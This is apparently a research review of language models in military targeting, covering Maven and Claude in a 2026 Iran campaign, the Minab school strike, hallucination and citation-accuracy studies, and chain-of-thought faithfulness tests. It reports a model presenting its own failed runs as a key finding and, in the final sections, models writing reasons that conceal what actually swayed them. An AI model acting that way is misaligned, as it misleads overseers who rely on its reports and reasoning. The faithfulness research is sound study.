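Britain has also chosen Palantir, and in September 2025 its defense ministry announced a partnership with the company, worth up to £750 million over five years, to develop AI for military decision-making, planning and targeting. The announcement is stronger evidence that Britain intends to use such AI than that its forces already do. The British trials with phones and tablets do not establish that a language model wrote what was on the screen.

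Information about the Israeli case comes from journalists, since the army has published little about it. In March 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had built a language model from intercepted Palestinian communications. Sources said the training data was a huge collection of phone conversations and text messages in spoken Arabic, which commercial models handled poorly. Analysts were meant to query the model about people under surveillance. According to the report, the unit sped up the work after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and was still training the model in the second half of 2024. The reporters could not establish whether it had been deployed.

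If it has, it poses a different problem from Maven's assistants, which can link to their source documents. An answer based on training alone cannot be traced to a single intercept, so an analyst who reads that a man "often speaks with" a militant would have to search for the calls separately. Adding retrieval could solve this, but it is unclear from the published account whether the unit did so.

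The model is also separate from Lavender and the Gospel, the Israeli systems best known from the war in Gaza. Journalists have described Lavender as scoring people on how likely they are to belong to armed groups and the Gospel as recommending buildings to attack, tasks that don't require a system to write prose.

### How often a model's text reaches a strike decision

The number of Maven accounts and the number of targets struck in Iran are public, but there is no published count of strikes in which the person who gave approval had read something a language model wrote. That count would matter more for targeting than any of the published figures.

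The companies that make the models may not know how militaries use them either. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or directly observe how the department used it. One of the company's executives asked a software vendor that supports the Pentagon about Claude's role in a particular operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

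The Pentagon is in a better position to find out, because Palantir's software keeps logs. An auditor could sample approved strikes and check whether a model had produced any text in the target folder or the commander's brief, which model it was, and whether anyone had opened the sources before approval. The audit would still miss some cases, such as when an analyst reads a model's summary and types the conclusion into the folder in their own words, because the folder would show only the analyst's name.

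## The Iran campaign of 2026 and the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on February 28, 2026, and US forces used Claude in it from the first day. That morning American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike set off a public argument about whether AI was to blame. A narrower question is whether text from a language model helped put the school on the target list or keep it there.

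### What Claude did in the campaign

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign with the help of Maven and the Claude model inside it, according to a Washington Post report that The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) summarizes. Two people familiar with the system told the Post that most parts of the military used Maven and Claude every day. US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

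Accounts conflict on what Claude contributed. The Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, relays reports of hundreds of such recommendations. But the Post's March 11 article credits the recommendations to Maven as a whole and says that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign.

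Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. Defense One describes it as an interface that does not directly recommend targets. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude scans and summarizes documents for Maven. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic says that US forces were using Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up target lists. The source may have had no way to know this, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

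Part of the disagreement may be over what "suggest" means. According to Defense One, Maven looks for possible targets by cross-referencing open sources with classified ones, probably including the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. Software that searches a database can "suggest" a building by moving an entry an analyst wrote ten years earlier to the top of a list, or by proposing a place nobody had considered. The target would originate with the machine only in the second case, and the Post's sources did not distinguish between the two. Claude could have helped with either without drawing up a list itself, for instance by turning an officer's question into a search or by describing the results.

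Retellings have made the claims stronger. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Post gave that number for targets struck, so the article probably merged two claims. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the school strike unclear, but then says the school was on an "AI-generated target list". The Post's sources said the school was on a target list but did not tell the newspaper who or what had put it there. A former senior defense official told the Post that the United States had spent decades preparing targets in Iran and that it would be surprising if the building wasn't already on a list.

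### How the school stayed on the target list

The school's building used to be part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images that the Post examined with experts show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. In 2022 more walls went up around another building in the complex that is now a medical clinic.

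American databases continued to list the site as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target database holds thousands of locations, each with an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for Minab was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. According to the New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and Iran's navy was not a top priority.

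The Post's sources disagreed about what the planners thought the building was. One said the file identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. Most later reports say the building was listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility.

In 2019 an analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report, apparently by Bloomberg, that The Decoder relays. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterward, but no one updated its entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes a similar account that CNN's sources gave in July, in which another surveillance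 system had detected that the site was different, but this information did not make it into the official records. The two accounts probably describe the same event.

The Decoder also reports, citing the New York Times, that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the wall and the playground. If the figure is right, outdated imagery can't be the whole explanation, since a careful look at it could have revealed a school.

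The next chance to catch the error came during preparations for the war. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. The Pentagon's software for developing targets had such warnings built in. It is unclear whether that software was Maven or whether a warning appeared on the Minab entry.

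Planners added hundreds of locations to the target set in the last weeks before the attack, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had more likely been on Central Command's list for years, as a deliberate target that analysts had selected from intelligence and satellite images. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but nobody has reported whether they did.

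It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. The volume of work may help explain why a commander would skip it. At the normal peacetime pace, a team handling one batch at a time would need 500 working days to vet 1,000 targets.

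Specialists in civilian harm might have provided another check, but none of them reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg's September investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes that investigation. Hegseth had cut about 90 percent of the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and nine of the ten people on Central Command's civilian casualty team, according to Politico figures cited by Air Force Times. A reviewer looking for signs of civilian use would not have needed secret intelligence to find the school, because it appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report cited by Albergotti.

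### The strike and its death toll

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its findings on September 17. It concluded that Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school twice between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes its finding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". The first missile struck the lower floor, and children then moved to the upper floor, which the second missile struck.

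This is consistent with the view that the strike was a mistake. The missiles hit the site planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what was there. A civilian-harm estimate for a naval building would not have included a hundred children in class.

The mission's report gives two death tolls, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The second count matches that of Airwars, a research group that documents civilian harm, and probably comes from there. Airwars spent months checking open sources and identified 157 victims by name, according to its article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. The UN investigators could not make their own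 count on the ground because Iran did not give them the access they asked for, according to Yeung's (2026) CNN article *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*.

Most of the higher counts came early. In March, the Post reported at least 175 dead, citing Iranian state media. NPR reported at least 165 in a story carried by WYSU (2026). The condition of the bodies made counting hard. One father told the Post that he could identify his younger son only by the shoes. A count of remains is more likely than a list of checked names to include the same person twice.

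Other differences in the death toll probably come from copying errors. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives Iranian state media's total as 168. An Egypt Independent article, apparently from CNN, gives 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. The Associated Press version seems more likely to be right, since Airwars' upper limit for all deaths is also 168.

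The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by striking while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The State Department rejected the report as not credible. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case". Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply, so they had to judge from the outside what American planners knew.

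The UN report states that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it sufficiently, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The American officials who spoke to reporters mostly described stale data about a naval base. The UN finding complicates that account, because intelligence about a commander would presumably have been recent and would have given someone a new reason to look at the building.

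### Human error or too much trust in Maven

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts for overlooking changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or for failing to enter what they knew in the database. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and pointed to a common kind of human error in wartime, according to the version reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

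Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg a different emphasis, listing too much reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time staff needed to build and check lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the investigators' findings. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than the findings he describes.

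Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The company seems to be right on the first point, since the government's analysts maintain the database. But if users believed that Maven checked the data and Palantir believed that it did not, nobody was checking the data.

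Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight than Albergotti's article on what happened inside Central Command, because they had taken part in the review and his article appeared less than three weeks after the strike. However, they were anonymous, and blaming software can be convenient for an organization whose officers approved the target. Albergotti's claim about what AI would have noticed is also hard to reconcile with what happened, since Maven was in use and apparently nobody had connected it to the 2019 note or set it to search Iranian business listings.

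The two explanations are compatible. People left the entry wrong for a decade, and the belief that Maven would catch such errors may explain why the last reviewers missed it. Defense One blames the speed of targeting, which could also explain the reviewers' mistake but not why the entry had gone uncorrected for ten years. Overlooking a danger because a machine gave no warning is a form of automation bias, and it can happen without a persuasive explanation or any text from the machine. It is also unclear from the reports whether the reviewers would have checked the building themselves if they hadn't expected Maven to catch errors. With so many targets and so little time, they might not have.

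CNN's sources said people ignored alerts, while Bloomberg's sources said no alert appeared. Both accounts can be true if one program warned that the data was old and Maven did not detect that this particular site had changed. But if an alert did appear on the Minab entry, the people who dismissed it trusted the software too little.

No public evidence shows that a language model's text misled anyone about the school. Nobody has published a model-written summary, brief or chat answer about the site, or publicly confirmed that Claude produced one. The New York Times reported that investigators looked into whether AI models were to blame. The Pentagon has not released the logs or the target folder, which could show whether a reviewer read a model's text about the building.

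Suppose an officer had asked Claude about the building and the software had retrieved only the official entry. An accurate summary would have described a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the officer could have checked the citation and found that it matched. Source links help when a model misreports its source, but here the source was wrong. The date of the entry's last update would have been more useful. An answer that began "Nobody has updated this entry since 2015" (the year is invented) might have led the officer to look for a newer image. A fluent summary that left out the date would have made the old entry look current.

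### The unpublished inquiry

By March 11, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. Egypt Independent reported that the findings reached Central Command in April. An official attributed the further delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. On May 19, Admiral Cooper said only that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

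A US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, the Associated Press (2026) reported in July. CNN reported the same month that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On July 13, lawmakers called on the Pentagon to release the findings from its probe of the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). More than 120 Democrats in Congress had already asked Hegseth in March about the use of AI in the campaign.

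In September the Pentagon told CNN that the investigation was still under way, while officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not published it as of September 22.

### Central Command's new checks

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. It, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike. It isn't public how much of the new checking a language model does.

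Open sources are the most promising addition for a case like Minab. Targeting experts had proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person. This might well have caught a school with a playground and a business listing. It works less well for places with little public information, and an enemy can post false information where the software will find it.

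More AI checking could also strengthen the expectation, described by Bloomberg's sources, that Maven will catch any errors. Whether this does harm depends on how good the tool is. Suppose that ten of 1,000 entries are out of date and that reviewers working alone would catch six, leaving four. If the reviewers stop checking once they have a tool, one that catches eight leaves two, but one that catches three leaves seven, which is worse than having no tool. If they keep checking as before, either tool helps. To tell which case it is in, Central Command would need to know the tool's error rate and how reviewers behave once they have it, and it has published neither.

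Measuring the error rate requires tests on real operational data. An earlier Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. That program may have been built differently from Maven's new checks, but its users would have had the same trouble spotting errors from the screen.

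Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. When it flags an old entry, someone has to change the record, or the warning may end up like the analyst's note of 2019. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge". He has also said that targeting withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The military will need those people for some time, because the main database, which dates from the 1980s, depends heavily on manual entry and its replacement is years behind schedule.

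### Civilian deaths since Project Maven began

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that The Intercept published with Airwars in November, finds no evidence in the record of Project Maven that AI targeting makes strikes more accurate and spares civilians, as its supporters often argue. This is a fair challenge to the military, which has the data to support the claim if it is true. The rise in civilian deaths is weaker evidence that AI caused harm, because the number of deaths also depends on how many strikes there are, whether they fall on cities or open country, and how much risk to civilians commanders accept.

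The analysis opens with a case from 2019, five years before Claude reached classified networks. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Three men were inside, on their way home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, whom Shabibi identifies as Barakat, lost his right arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not identify the people inside. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

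## Tests of accuracy: invented facts and sources in intelligence summaries

The record behind the Minab strike was out of date before any software processed it. Language models can also introduce errors when summarizing correct records. Researchers have measured how often this happens in news, law and general research, but have published very little on military text.

### Why models invent facts

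In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace invented facts to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can reliably give a stranger's birthday only if the date appears often in that text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

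The proof links generating statements to classifying them as true or false. A language model can be used as a crude classifier by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. This classification often fails where the data contain no pattern to learn. The use of one building in a provincial town, for example, is as arbitrary as a person's birthday and may appear in the data once or never. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of classification errors. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, which the first stage of training encourages.

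In the second stage, developers try to improve the model's answers and judge progress largely by tests that reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right adds a tenth of a point on average. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent.

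Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them, which could matter when an officer asks a leading question. The paper also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model's written summary may therefore leave out some of the doubt that a reviewer needs, even when the model carries a signal of it.

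Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing firm, and it can also leave out relevant text. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, built an assistant that selects five passages from a manual but gives the model at most 4,000 characters, so only about three passages arrive whole. When fighter pilots rated its answers on the weaknesses of one formation, every pilot gave all three models tested 3 out of 5. Because the models had all received the same passages, Dantas attributed the scores to the retrieval.

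Models can also invent facts when summarizing conflicting reports. Suppose one report places a launcher at a depot on Monday and another describes the depot as empty on Tuesday. A model asked for a short summary might write that a launcher "has been at the depot since Monday". Neither report supports that claim, though the sentence could cite both.

### Five errors in a summary

A hypothetical report might read, "In March 2024, a new source with no record of reliability said that the warehouse might hold rockets." A model could misreport it in several ways.

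| Error | What the summary might contain | How a reviewer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "The warehouse holds drones." | Compare the claim with the report |
| Invented source | A citation to a second report that does not exist | Try to open it |
| Real source that does not support the claim | "Militants fired rockets from the warehouse," with a link to the report | Read the cited passage |
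| Dropped caveat | "A source said that the warehouse holds rockets." | Read the passage and notice what is missing |
| Stale fact restated as current | "The warehouse may now hold rockets." | Check the date and search for newer reports |

Software can catch most invented sources by blocking any citation that matches no record. Dropped caveats and outdated facts are harder to find because the link works and the sentence resembles the source. They may also do the most damage in targeting, where a commander's decision can depend on whether a source said "might" and how old the information is.

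### Tests on news, law and research

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of chatbot answers to news questions. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that 45 percent of the 2,709 answers had a significant problem and 81 percent had at least a minor one. EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20 percent of answers.

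Sourcing was the weakest point, and its quality varied greatly by product. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of Gemini's answers but in fewer than 25 percent of each other product's answers. A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU lists invented links, unverifiable claims about sources and an overconfident tone as separate faults, which is sensible because an answer can have one without the others.

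These figures describe free consumer products from 2025, and the technology has improved considerably since then. The BBC found significant problems in 51 percent of answers in February 2025, and the comparable figure had fallen to 37 percent in the later study. (The 37 percent presumably covers only the BBC's share of the answers, since the figure for all the broadcasters was 45 percent.) Maven's assistants also draw on a controlled store of records, so they should cite sources better than a chatbot searching the open web. But intelligence reports are often fragments, unlike news articles, which are complete and edited.

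Legal research tools are a closer match, because they retrieve documents from a curated database for professionals who must cite them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, although vendors had promoted retrieval as a way to avoid or eliminate hallucinations. An answer can cite a real case but misstate what it decided, so even a true promise of genuine citations could falsely reassure lawyers.

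Newer tests examine research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews two of them. On DRBench, a set of 100 doctoral-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78 percent of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy. Because the two tests grade differently, the gap does not show that one set of systems was far worse, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either kind of score.

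Where these systems make errors seems to depend on the strength of the model. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced faulty citations through three systems in which several agents pass information along, and compared the process to a game of telephone. The system built on a smaller model invented information at every stage. In the two with stronger models, the main fault was a citation error by the coordinating agent, which assembles the final report. A wrong link under a true sentence is less dangerous than an invented fact, but it makes the sentence harder for a reviewer to confirm.

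A summary can also get every fact right and miss the point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its staff's work and graded them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard and that models struggled to identify the key findings in research tasks.

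The same mistake might occur in a target file if a drone's camera failed for two hours and the summary reported two hours without civilian movement. A reviewer who checked the times against the log would find them correct.

### Two Brazilian tests on military manuals

The two tests closest to targeting come from Brazil's Institute for Advanced Studies, and both are small. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant that answers from the Brazilian Air Force's manual for identifying electronic targets, such as radars and command posts. Four image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test with the manual at hand. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, with an average time of 26.5 minutes. The assistant, using its main model, Qwen 2.5, scored 8 in 7.1 minutes. That equals the lowest of the four analysts' scores, although the paper describes it as matching the human score.

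The researchers ran three models in two modes. In one, the model gave only the letter of its answer. In the other, it also had to write a justification of two to four lines, which the researchers consider essential for auditing.

| Model | Letter only | With written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 8 of 10, 7.1 minutes | 8 of 10, 20.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) | 8 of 10, 23.7 minutes | 8 of 10, 38.0 minutes |
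| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 7 of 10, 0.5 minutes | 5 of 10, 7.4 minutes |

Asking for written reasons made none of the models more accurate and removed most of Qwen's speed advantage, leaving it slower than the fastest analyst, who finished in 15 minutes. Dantas and colleagues suggest that Llama did worse because an early mistake in its justification led it to an answer that fit the mistake. That is plausible, but a difference of two questions could easily be chance, and the two modes also used different randomness settings. All three models ran on a laptop and are much weaker than those in Maven, so the scores are little guide to Maven's accuracy. The results are mainly useful as a warning against quoting the speed of answers without reasons alongside the auditability of answers with them, as if a user could have both.

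The study did not measure trust. The analysts never worked with the assistant, but the researchers plan to have them use it in a later phase and to give them a standard trust questionnaire. The air-combat study came a little closer by having three pilots rate 15 answers for adequacy. The averages for the three models ran from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. The pilots also gave clarity 4.33 and the relevance of the retrieved material 3.67. As Dantas acknowledges, the panel was too small to compare the models statistically. The ratings show that the pilots mostly liked the answers, but not whether they would have relied on a bad one.

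Neither study used intelligence reports, which may conflict, go out of date or come from a source who is lying. The Pentagon has compared Claude with human staff, probably on material closer to such reports, but it has not published the comparisons.

### Forty claims at 2 percent each

A low error rate per claim can still put errors in a large share of documents. If a target package contains 40 factual claims and each independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 percent. The package therefore has about a 55 percent chance of containing at least one error. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require an error rate per claim of about 0.13 percent, or one in 780.

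Real errors tend to cluster, because several claims often come from the same report. If the 40 claims came in ten groups of four that were right or wrong together, the chance of at least one error would fall to 18 percent. But each faulty package would contain at least four false claims, and a reviewer who compared them would find no contradiction.

The 2 percent is only an illustration. At the citation accuracy reported on DRBench, between two and nine of 40 citations would fail to support their claims. Many such errors would be harmless, like a misnamed road, and packages that people write contain errors too. No error rate has been published for those, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model makes the packages better or worse. At one minute per claim, a reviewer needs 40 minutes to check a text that the model wrote in seconds, and may not have that long in dynamic targeting.

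### Sourcing rules and words for probability

US intelligence agencies already have rules against several of these errors. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets standards for analysis, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence, and may not put both in the same sentence. They must also distinguish what their sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions. The companion Directive 206 covers how to cite sources and describe their quality.

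The way a model usually writes fits these rules poorly. It may use "likely", "probably" and "appears to" in one paragraph for variety, whereas a trained analyst would be expected to change the word only to change the meaning. Its citations normally identify a document without describing how good the source is.

Instructing a model to use the official terms is easy, and the output would then appear to meet the standard. Whether it does depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. To test this, someone would need to collect a few hundred statements that the model had marked "likely" and check whether 55 to 80 percent of them proved true. There is some reason to expect poor calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4, an older model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage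 of training and less so after the second. Analysts' judgments also need this kind of scoring.

### Whether training can remove the errors

Some researchers think part of the problem is permanent. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from the fact that a model does a fixed amount of computing for an input of a given length. On their computer, a small Llama model ran about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. The amount of computing grows roughly with the square of the input's length. A theorem from 1965 guarantees that some problems need more steps than that, so a model given one of them will either answer wrongly or be right by luck.

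They extend the argument to checking answers. Confirming by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing about 10^17 routes. A second model could not verify the answer because it has the same limits as the first.

The argument is sound for an answer that a model produces in one step, but models can usually write out intermediate results and do more computation for each. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because every step has the same limit and the model will run out of room on the largest problems. Running out of room is a real constraint, but the limit on each step is a weak objection, since people also do long division in steps that are individually easy. A model can also write a program for ordinary software to run, and Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model. Or it can report that the task is too big, which is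 not a hallucination.

For targeting, the argument's larger weakness is that it concerns a different kind of error. Assigning dozens of jammers or aircraft to targets can be the sort of heavy calculation it describes, and a language model should leave that to optimization software. Summarizing ten reports is not a heavy calculation, and a model that drops the word "possibly" from a summary does not do so for lack of computing power.

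Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* applies the argument to Agent Network, a Pentagon project meant to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, replies in the article that such systems already do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He may well be right, but his reply addresses whether the systems are useful, and Sikka doubted whether they are correct. Pashkov does worry about confident agents that run without a log or a responsible human.

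*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* credits Xu and colleagues (2024) with a more general proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that hallucinations can be made negligibly rare if the training data are good enough. That seems sufficient for everyday use, but it is less reassuring in war, which produces unusual inputs, some of which an enemy can create on purpose.

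Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that language models must invent facts, and they give a deliberately trivial counterexample. A program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. It would be of little use to a commander with a question outside that set. In practice, staff must decide how often they will accept "I don't know" in exchange for fewer inventions, and a test that gives no credit for that answer encourages developers to build models that guess.

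A second model can reduce these errors without new training by checking each citation, which only requires reading a sentence and the passage it cites. If both models come from the same developer, the checker may miss the same errors as the first, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The checker also has access only to what the search returned. If the search missed a report that a depot is empty, every sentence placing a launcher there can still pass.

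## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Checking a citation shows whether a document supports a sentence, but not whether the document influenced the model's recommendation. A model can recommend a strike because of one fact and write about another, and every source it cites may still be genuine.

### Correct answers, plausible reasons and faithful reasons

Suppose a model identifies a building as a command post and gives the antennas on its roof as the reason. The reason is plausible if a competent reviewer would accept antennas as evidence, and faithful if the model used the antennas to reach its answer. But the model might have taken the label "command post" from an old report and mentioned antennas because descriptions of command posts usually do. The reason would then be unfaithful, though it would be just as persuasive and the answer could still be correct.

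A post-hoc rationale is a justification composed to fit an answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes it from a spurious reasoning chain, whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. A careful reader has some chance of noticing the missing connection in a spurious chain, but a good post-hoc rationale has no such gap.

The reasoning that many models write before they answer, called a chain of thought, can be an after-the-fact justification, because the answer may already be fixed when the first step appears. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and having the model answer at once. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after ten, the last eight probably did nothing to produce it. They also note that an after-the-fact reason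 can still be faithful. A model could settle on an answer immediately and then correctly report what settled it.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured both on several datasets and found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It did find that when the final answer depended less faithfully on the reasoning, the model's probabilities were more spread out among the possible answers, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. An unfaithful reason may therefore be a mild warning that the model was unsure, but a reviewer reading a confident paragraph would see neither the unfaithfulness nor the uncertainty.

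### The hint test

Researchers can't look up a model's true reason for an answer, so they usually introduce one. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as the cause and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. They exclude cases in which the model keeps its first answer, because the hint had no visible effect.

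Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the approach in 2023. They showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the right options, could sway models whose explanations never mentioned it. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not more likely to be faithful than a short one.

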